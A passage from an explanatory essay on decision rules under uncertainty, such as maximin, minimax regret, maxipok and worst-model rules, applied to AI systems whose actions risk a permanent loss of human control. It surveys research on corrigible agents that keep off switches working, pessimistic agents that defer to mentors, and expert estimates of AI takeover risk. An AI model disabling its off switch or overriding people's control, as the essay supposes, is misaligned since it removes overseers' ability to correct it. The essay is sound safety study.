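According to Harsanyi, maximin and its variants were the prevailing view of how to decide under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. He cites the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. Wald averaged the results within each possible state of the world and then took the worst of those averages, so his version compares models of the world rather than single outcomes. Theorists then noticed that maximin and its variants often produced decisions nobody would accept, and expected utility replaced them.

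Rawls (1999; first edition 1971) applied maximin to a new question in *A Theory of Justice*. He asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, wealth or position in it. He argues that they would choose as if an enemy were going to assign their place, and so would secure equal basic liberties first.

Rawls does not recommend maximin as a general guide, and he describes a case where it fails. One option yields either 0 or n points, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, following maximin means giving up a chance at 1,000 points to guarantee a thousandth of a point.

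Harsanyi thought the rule failed much more widely. In his example, someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin therefore requires the person to take the New York job, however safe the flight is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. He argued that maximin fails in this way because it violates the continuity axiom.

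The example also depends on an assumption Harsanyi states in passing, that the person has no chance of dying soon from any other cause. Without it, staying in New York could also end in death, and maximin would rank the jobs equally. Hold's background risk creates the same problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies on Rawls's behalf that choosing a society's principles is unlike ordinary choices, because people choose only once and can't renegotiate if it goes badly. Collapse is also irrevocable, which is a good reason to make L large. But permanence does not show that any chance of the loss, however small, outweighs every possible gain. Most people are willing to fly, for example, even though death in a plane crash is also irrevocable.

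### Rawls's conditions and collapse

Rawls thinks maximin is plausible when a situation has three features, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

- Nobody has reliable estimates of the probabilities.
- The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) to defend precaution against environmental threats. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation under uncertainty, quotes his example, in which option A brings either $100 or a gunshot and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to choose B. Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions, and adds that the threat must be realistic. A reply,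 *There is no core to precaution* (2009), argues that his principle doesn't match people's intuitions even in the central cases, and that a collection of practices from navigation does better.

People could hardly accept collapse, and estimates of its probability are unreliable. But an unreliable estimate can still be informative. If Bold's chance of collapse is between 1% and 10%, Bold is better than Hold whenever L is below 350 and worse whenever L is above 4,850. The choice depends on where in that range the probability lies only when L is between those two values.

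The condition about gains is much harder to meet. *‘We simply do not know’* points out that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. The difference between 100 and 150 is not trivial to someone whose illness Bold would cure. If the gains were trivial, there would be little need for a special rule. In the earlier example where success had a utility of only 101 for Cautious and 102 for Bold, Hold's expected utility was within one point of the best option's. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin leads to sensible choices only when it sacrifices almost no expected utility.

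The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* credits Aldred with a way to rescue the condition. Some outcomes may be so bad that no gain, however large, could make up for them. Rawls says something similar about liberty. He thinks free people have a "highest-order interest" in being able to revise their own aims, and would not risk this for more wealth. Collapse would take this ability away, so anyone who agrees with Rawls has a reason to treat gains above today's position as unimportant by comparison. But someone who doesn't already share this judgement about the value of agency has no reason to accept maximin.

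According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that the lack of reliable probabilities plays only a minor part in his argument. This affects what would count as a reason to drop maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from giving bad outcomes extra attention even when the probabilities are known. Better estimates of the chance of collapse would weaken a case for maximin based on pessimism, but not one based on extra attention to bad outcomes.

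Maximin also needs an option with an acceptable guaranteed minimum, and Hold no longer has one if it carries a background risk. Gardiner requires threats to be realistic, which could exclude that one-in-a-billion risk, but somebody has to decide what counts as realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Resnik's account, scientific arguments can make a threat plausible even if people think it almost impossible. By that standard, the background risk might still count.

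In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the further difficulty that the precautionary principle does not specify whether to assess decisions one at a time or together. Suppose precaution applies above a one-in-1,000 chance of collapse, and each new AI system adds a one-in-10,000 chance. No single system reaches the threshold, but a thousand systems with independent risks bring the total risk to about 9.5%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to assess such decisions together.

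### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is meant to account for what people lose by playing safe, which maximin ignores. An option's regret in a given situation is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome any option would have produced there. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

To apply it, suppose anything that would make Cautious collapse would also make Bold collapse. That leaves three situations, and the table gives each option's regret in each, with collapse scored at 0.

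| Option | Both would succeed | Only Bold would collapse | Both would collapse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Cautious | 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bold | 0 | 110 | 100 | 110 |

If Bold would have succeeded, choosing Hold means missing 50 points. This is Hold's largest regret, and it is smaller than the largest regret of either other option, so Hold is also the minimax regret choice. But minimax regret and maximin can give different results. If Bold's success were worth more than 220, Bold would have the smallest maximum regret. It would then be the minimax regret choice even if its chance of collapse were 99%, because minimax regret, like maximin, doesn't use probabilities.

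Background risk does not necessarily produce a tie. If a disaster would cause collapse whatever the system did, every option has a regret of 0 in that situation, so the ranking stays the same. But if Cautious or Bold would have prevented the disaster, Hold's regret is 150, and Cautious comes first even if that situation has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring.

Adding an option that the system would never choose can also change the result. For example, a new option might pay 210 whenever Bold would succeed and otherwise end in collapse. Hold's largest regret would then rise to 110, the same as Bold's and the new option's, while Cautious's would stay at 100. The system would switch from Hold to Cautious, although neither option's payoffs have changed.

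Theorists disagree about whether minimax regret or maximin better expresses precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying and a chemical that might save it. Losing the lake scores −12, and the chemical's harm to animals scores −5. If the lake dies despite the chemical, the total is −17, so maximin recommends not adding it. Minimax regret recommends adding it, because that choice can turn out at most 5 worse than the alternative, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Hansson argues that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, so maximin is the better interpretation. For collapse, the disagreement matters most when the same action might cause or prevent it.

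### Putting human control first

Lexical priority ranks one aim above another, so that no gain in the second makes up for any loss of the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Rawls gives basic liberties this kind of priority over wealth, and a designer could similarly rank human control of an AI system above the system's usefulness.

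Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops such an objective in detail. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five values, in this order:

1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: keep the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
4. Low impact: avoid actions that change how achievable a range of other goals is.
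5. Task reward: do the job well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these values, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with larger weights on the earlier ones. The first four values lie between −1 and 1, and the task reward lies between −B and B. Since the task reward has a limit, large enough finite weights can stop it from outweighing the safety values. Nayebi requires that

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

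α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is the size of side-effect penalty that the low-impact weight has to outweigh. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, for example, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are large enough. An action with a side-effect penalty of 0.1 then costs 2.1 points, and the task reward can't vary by more than 2.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where neither the agent nor the person sees everything, an agent following the best policy always waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and avoids side effects. It then does the task as well as it can within those limits. If the agent has learned its values imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

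None of this is enough to make the agent beneficial, and Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on average. The guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant overseer, who switches the agent off whenever stopping has a higher expected value than continuing. Under the deference rule, an agent that proposed Bold would wait for an answer, and the overseer would still have to decide whether the gain was worth a 2% chance of collapse.

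The weights also don't give human control strict priority when the probability of losing it is small. The penalties for switch access and low impact depend on how much an action changes expected values, so they shrink as harm becomes less likely. Suppose collapse would disable the switch and make every other goal unreachable, and task values are rescaled so that collapse is −1 and Bold's success is 1. With the weights above, Cautious scores 0.42, Hold 0.33 and Bold 0.08, leaving out deference and truthfulness, which are the same for all three options.

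Strict lexical priority would rank Hold first. The weighted sum ranks Cautious first because the inequalities cover only penalties of at least 0.1, and Cautious's penalty is 0.001. Raising the combined weight on switch access and low impact from 44 to more than about 132 would put Hold first, but the sum could still rank an option with a smaller chance of collapse above Hold. Like λ and α, these weights stand in for L.

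Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. The extension discounts each later step by a factor γ and requires every safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and S is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With γ that low, a permanent loss counts for at most an eighth more than a loss lasting one step. The guarantee therefore does not cover values of γ close to 1, which an objective needs to give much weight to whether a loss is permanent.

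Attackers might also modify the agent. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible but can't rule out a later collapse.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If collapse is the catastrophe, maxipok is the same as maximin with the tie-break on probability, and it ranks Hold first. If Hold had a 1% chance of collapse, maxipok would rank Cautious first, so the rule does not always favour inaction.

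Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that it can give bad advice because it ignores differences between the futures that avoid catastrophe. The paper divides an action's benefit, compared with a baseline, into two parts:

benefit = (P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀).

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people avoid it. P₀ and K₀ are the same quantities for the baseline, and catastrophe is worth 0. With Hold as the baseline, Bold's benefit is −0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 50 = −2 + 49 = 47. Under maxipok, only the −2 counts, because it comes from the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

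In the paper's main example, governments could form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using bioweapons. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but the world government's permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 points without authoritarian control, the lower risk adds 1 point and the control removes 5. Under maxipok, governments should still form the world government.

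Ignoring the second part of the formula would be reasonable if nearly all futures were either very good or close to worthless. Bostrom acknowledged that the idea of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously, but suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible path. *Beyond Existential Risk* doubts this. For instance, a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care. Groups with different values might also divide the available resources, producing a future anywhere between the extremes. Bostrom's defenders could reply that smaller differences will fade, but the paper argues that advanced AI or a world government could make some of them permanent this century.

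The example assumes a 5% loss. If the loss were below 1%, maxipok would give the right answer, so the example shows that the rule can go wrong but not that it usually does. Maxipok is also easier to defend when the catastrophe is collapse, because people who keep their agency can correct many of the flaws in their future.

However, they can't correct a permanent loss of part of their agency. Collapse means total loss, so a system that only minimised its probability would accept a lasting dictatorship if the people under it kept some ability to steer events. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that Rawls's theory faces a similar conflict. People choosing principles for their society would have reason to reject a guarantee of equal political liberty, they argue, because those people would care greatly about existential risk and democracy may not always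 minimise it. An AI system that put avoiding collapse above everything else could likewise take away much of people's control over their own affairs to make total loss slightly less likely.

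## What if the probability of collapse is itself unknown?

The running example treats the probability of collapse as known, but informed people's estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to near certainty. Under some of the rules described so far, this uncertainty has little effect on which option is chosen, while under others it changes the choice.

### How far the estimates differ

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to collapse as defined here. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

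Using the mean estimate instead of the median can change the decision. Suppose an option is worth 150 if it succeeds and −500 if it leads to collapse. At the median estimate, a 5% chance of collapse, its expected value is 117.5, which beats Hold. At the mean, 16.2%, its expected value is 44.7, which does not. A designer who gives every researcher's answer equal weight and maximises expected value has to use the mean, so a minority with very high estimates has a large influence.

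Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers varied much less. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are weak evidence about the risk, because the models have probably learned from published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An AI system that estimated its own risk in this way could report a consensus that does not exist among people.

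Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a lecture that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, he told Patel in an interview that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking for himself, not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk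 next year at about 10%*).

Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences in what experts were asked. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report based on a survey in May and June 2026, covers an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 272 experts surveyed gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of passing that threshold within five years. None of these figures is an estimate of collapse, since people could recover from either kind of event.

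But people also disagree about the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who held opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field's result as two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If that is right, the experts mostly disagree about which model of the world is correct, and an average of their estimates, such as 16%, may be a figure that neither camp believes.

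### When the safety argument may be flawed

A very low estimate has a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in a paper on risks such as those people feared from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. The probability that a decision maker needs also includes the case where it is not:

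P(collapse) = P(sound) × P(collapse if sound) + P(flawed) × P(collapse if flawed).

Suppose a team calculates that a new system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing collapse. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of collapse is one in a thousand when it does, the possibility of a mistake adds a one-in-a-million chance of collapse. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, so further work to lower the calculated risk would barely reduce the total.

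The mistake can be in the theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic. One example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert.

A flaw could also make a calculation overstate the danger, but an estimate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. A second safety argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first's. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only one time in a million.

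The last factor in the formula is hard to estimate because a flawed safety argument does not show that the system is dangerous. Physicists could reasonably think that the risk from a particle accelerator would be tiny even if one calculation were wrong. For advanced AI, the estimates above give less reassurance about the risk that remains if a safety argument fails.

### Cautious under two models

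Suppose the designer has a good safety argument for Cautious, under which the chance of collapse is 0.0005, or half the figure used so far. The designer has 90% credence in this argument. The other 10% goes to a bad model, in which the chance of collapse is 0.1. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01045.

This is about ten times the original 0.1%, and the bad model accounts for 96% of it. Hold still scores 100 for certain.

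| Rule | Cautious with a known 0.1% risk | Cautious under two models | Choice between Hold and Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 109.89 | 108.85 | Cautious |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 108.7 | 96.3 | Hold |
| CVaR at 5% | 107.8 | 87.0 | Hold |
| Worst-model rule | 109.89 | 99 | Hold |

Expected value hardly changes because collapse still scores only 0. If collapse instead scores −L, Cautious now does worse than Hold once L exceeds about 847, compared with 9,890 when the risk was known to be 0.1%.

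CVaR and the variance penalty switch to Hold because of the overall probability of collapse, 0.01045, and would give the same scores if the designer knew for certain that the risk was 1.045%. The worst-model rule would not. It scores Cautious at 108.85 when the risk is known to be 1.045%, but at 99 when there are two models, because it then uses the expected value under the bad one (0.9 × 110).

### Ellsberg's urn

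The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people also treat known and unknown odds differently. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

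Most people prefer A to B and D to C. In both cases they pick the bet with known odds, one third for A and two thirds for D.

No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because preferring A to B implies that black is less likely than red, while preferring D to C implies that it is more likely. The choices also violate a version of the independence axiom, which says that a change common to both options should not reverse a preference between them. C and D are the same as A and B except that yellow now pays 100 in both.

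Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows these choices. The decision maker keeps a set of credible models instead of a single one, and scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the set:

score = minimum over the models in the set of the option's expected utility.

This is the worst-model rule. In the urn, the set could contain every mix from no black balls to 60. The worst mix for B has no black balls, so B scores 0, while A scores 33.3. C also scores 33.3, because there may be no yellow balls, and D scores 66.7. The rule picks A over B and D over C.

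Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for expected utility. They kept the independence axiom only for mixtures with a sure result. They also added an axiom that favours hedging, under which someone who finds two options equally good never thinks a coin toss between them is worse than either. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have unknown odds. Tossing a coin to choose between them removes that uncertainty, because the chance of winning is then exactly one third whatever the mix of black and yellow balls.

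The worst-model rule is less extreme than maximin because it still averages over outcomes within each model. If collapse scores 0, the rule rejects Cautious only if the chance of collapse is above 9.1% in at least one model in the set. If collapse scores −10,000, that threshold falls to about 0.1%.

The size of L therefore matters as much here as it does for expected value. If collapse scored 0, the rule would choose Bold over Hold unless Bold's risk of collapse was above one third in at least one model in the set. The rule guards against a mistaken probability but doesn't correct a score for collapse that is too mild.

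Its choices can also be odd when every option carries some risk. Suppose that, under one credible model, Hold carries a 12% chance of collapse from a disaster the AI would have prevented. Hold's worst-model score is then 88, so the rule chooses Cautious, whose worst-model score is 99. These scores come from different models that may not both be true, so the comparison may not describe any single world.

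### Using the credences

The worst-model rule also ignores how credible each model is once it is in the set. Cautious scores 99 whether the designer's credence in the bad model is 50% or one in a million.

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses the credences, called smooth ambiguity aversion. The decision maker works out an option's expected value under each model, passes it through a concave function φ and then averages the results by credence:

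score = (credence 1 × φ(expected value 1)) + (credence 2 × φ(expected value 2)) + …

Because φ is concave, a model with a low expected value lowers the score more than an equally credible model with a high expected value raises it. The mathematics is the same as for diminishing returns, but applied to differences between models instead of between outcomes.

One possible choice is φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where a larger θ means more aversion to model uncertainty. Converted back to points, Cautious under the two models is worth 108.1 when θ is 0.1, 101.3 when θ is 1 and 99.8 when θ is 3. The choice changes to Hold at about θ = 2.3. If the credence in the bad model were only 1%, it would change at about 4.6, because a less credible danger changes the choice only when aversion is higher. As θ grows without limit, the score approaches the worst-model score of 99. The designer doesn't need a sharp cutoff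 for which models to include, but has to supply both θ and the credences, and experts disagree about the credences.

### CVaR as a worst-model rule

CVaR is a worst-model rule with a particular set of models. At level α, it equals an option's lowest expected value across all models in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the original model.

At α = 5%, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to 20. This raises Bold's chance of collapse from 2% to 40%, so its score is 0.6 × 150 = 90, the same as in the earlier calculation. Cautious's chance of collapse under the two models rises from 1.045% to 20.9%, which gives it a score of 87.

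This is a more useful way to think about α than "the worst 5% of cases". A designer who sets α at 5% is protected if the estimated chance of collapse is too low by a factor of up to 20. This protection has two limits. If the designer had used only the safety argument's 0.0005, the adversary could have raised it to no more than 1%. CVaR would then have been 108.9, and the rule would have chosen Cautious, although the bad model's figure is 200 times the estimate. And if the designer's model leaves out some route to collapse, it gives that route a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 20.

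### Which models enter the set

The worst model in the set determines the score, so the result depends mostly on which models the designer admits. If the designer admits every conceivable model, at least one will make collapse certain for any given option, and the rule becomes as unhelpful as maximin is when every option can fail. With only the designer's favourite model in the set, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value.

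If an expert's authority is enough to admit a model to the set, the most worried expert determines the score. An option worth 150 without collapse and 0 with it scores 45 when the set covers the middle 90% of researchers' answers, because the highest of those answers is a 70% chance of collapse. Adding Yampolskiy's 99.9% lowers the score to 0.15, and adding sceptics would not raise it, however many there were.

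Economists who use worst-case methods, including Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, often start from one trusted model and also consider others that would be hard to distinguish from it using data. This works well for inflation or interest rates, which have long records. For collapse, the only possible record is that it has not happened yet, and very different models fit that record.

Engineers have a similar difficulty. Much of the research on robust planning assumes the system already knows roughly how likely each action is to lead to each result in every situation. As Cohen and Hutter point out in work described below, a system could learn these probabilities only by exploring, which would require observing every failure the planning is supposed to prevent.

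### The price of learning by trial

Evidence can shrink the set, but trying Cautious to see what happens is an expensive way to get it. Suppose the system takes the risk of Cautious ten separate times and nothing goes wrong. The chance of ten safe runs is 0.9995^10, or 99.5%, under the good model and 0.9^10, or 34.9%, under the bad one. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in the bad model falls from 10% to

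(0.1 × 0.349) / (0.1 × 0.349 + 0.9 × 0.995) = 3.7%.

This raises CVaR at 5% from 87 to 100.7, so Cautious now ranks narrowly above Hold under that rule. The worst-model score stays at 99 as long as the bad model remains in the set.

The denominator is the overall chance of getting through all ten runs without collapse, which is 93%. Before the trials begin, there is therefore a 7% chance that they will end in collapse, or 65% if the bad model is true. Getting the credence in the bad model below 1% takes 23 safe runs, and the chance of collapse during those runs is 10%. Anyone able to act on the results will see a clean record, because a collapse would leave nobody with the power to do so.

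The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere else, and two lines of research look for it in a human supervisor.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that combines the worst-model rule with a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models and gives each a credence above zero. As it receives observations and rewards, it updates these credences by Bayes' theorem.

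The agent ranks the models by credence and adds them to a set, starting from the top, until their total credence exceeds a fraction β. It then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst model in the set. An agent with β = 0.95 is called "95% pessimistic".

When the agent evaluates Cautious, its 90% credence in the good model does not exceed 95%, so the bad model joins the set and the agent prefers Hold. After ten safe runs, its credence in the good model is 96.3%, so the bad model drops out and the agent prefers Cautious. But the agent would not have done those runs itself, so either the mentor did them and took the 7% risk, or the evidence came from elsewhere.

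At each step the agent also decides whether to let the mentor act. It picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, with probabilities set by its credences, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the mentor's score exceeds the agent's own pessimistic score by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best pessimistic score is zero.

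The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as people losing the ability to switch off a power grid for the first time. The true model of the world has a twin that matches it exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before E therefore can't change the ratio of the twin's credence to the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always in the agent's set of models. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

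Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent ever causing E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the agent's initial credence in the true model and c is the twin's credence divided by the true model's. The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it, and the proof does not need the reward function to be the right one.

The bound can require a β very close to 1. If w is 1% and the twin is a millionth as credible as the true model, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten billion. The 95% pessimism in the earlier example would guarantee nothing. Events that take a longer program to describe will usually have less credible twins, so they require a β even closer to 1. A long period under the mentor's control would help, because it raises the agent's credence in the true model before the agent acts alone.

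Two other results show that the agent can still perform well in the long run despite this caution. Its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the first more than half the time.

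However, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, so it will probably refuse Cautious if the mentor always would. The guarantee applies to all unprecedented events, including good ones, so the agent also leaves the first cure for a disease to the mentor.

The theorem also has several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's models, and the mentor's behaviour is among its models of the mentor.
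- A program within set limits of time and memory can recognise the event from the history of actions and observations.
- The rewards that the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive amount.

The first assumption matters most for collapse, because people worry most about possibilities that nobody has modelled. A list of all computable models would be long enough to make the assumption plausible, but no computer could work through it. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, and their results on performance and deferral hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long either takes.

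The guarantee also doesn't cover the mentor's own actions. If the mentor took the steps that lead to gradual disempowerment, the agent's adherence to precedent would not prevent it.

### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian credences, which are hard to compute in complex environments. In each of many rounds, an agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

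Most learning theory judges an agent by the sum or average of its payoffs, which can hide a disaster. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a disaster.

Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe minus the agent's chance. They want regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of them. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

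It also needs some way to apply old advice to new situations. This relies on an assumption called "local generalization", that advice given in one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. Under this assumption, the loss of safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, the goal is provably impossible in general. For any agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

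In the proof, situations are spread evenly along a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section doesn't help with the next. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. It gets no advice on at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and will be wrong about half the time. With the constant set at 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 0.0025%, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

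The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Formally, it must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case:

1. Keep a list of policies that the mentor might be following, with a weight on each.
2. Now and then, ask the mentor at random and reduce the weight of policies that predicted the wrong action.
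3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. Find the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is close enough, act. If not, ask.

Because the weights make mistakes rare and the distance check limits their size, both the regret and the share of rounds with questions go to zero.

How fast this happens depends on n, the number of features needed to describe a situation. The bound on regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of rounds, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million rounds with one feature give a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 questions. Ten features give 0.52 and 720,000. A real system might do better than these upper limits, but the choices that could lead to collapse surely involve more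 than ten features.

An agent that cares only about avoiding catastrophe ranks Hold first, however large the benefits of Cautious. Bostrom's maxipok rule gives the same ranking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions permanently rule out some future outcomes.

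A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has tried neither. Without outside information, trying either action risks permanent low reward, and avoiding it risks missing the high reward. A mentor who knows which action is which can tell the agent in a single reply.

Their main result is that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate at which it asks questions falls towards zero. This holds without resets and with infinitely many possible situations. The proof relies on the catastrophe-avoiding algorithm never using the payoffs, which means its guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition treats ending up on a different path from the mentor as a catastrophe.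 An agent that is safe in this sense mostly reaches the same situations as the mentor, and so earns nearly the same reward.

In both papers, the mentor's judgement sets the standard. If the mentor would choose Bold, an agent that imitates the mentor perfectly has zero regret and a 2% chance of causing collapse. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

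## Is extra weight on bad outcomes rational, and whose attitude should count?

CVaR and maximin both weight bad outcomes by more than their probabilities. Under expected utility theory, this is a mistake because it violates the independence axiom. If the axiom is right, a cautious designer can express caution only through the utilities, for example by giving collapse a very low score. If it is wrong, the designer can also give bad outcomes extra weight.

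### Allais's two choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. He used sums of money, but the same problem arises with the values in the running example. Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases, and someone faces two separate choices.

| Option | 1 case | 10 cases | 89 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 100 for sure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
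| First choice: gamble | 0 | 150 | 100 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

In the first choice, the gamble brings a 1% chance of a collapse that could have been avoided. In the second, collapse is very likely either way, so the larger prize is tempting. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that in Allais's version, with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, most people take the sure thing in the first choice and try for the larger prize in the second.

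No utility function u can produce both choices. Preferring 100 for sure means that

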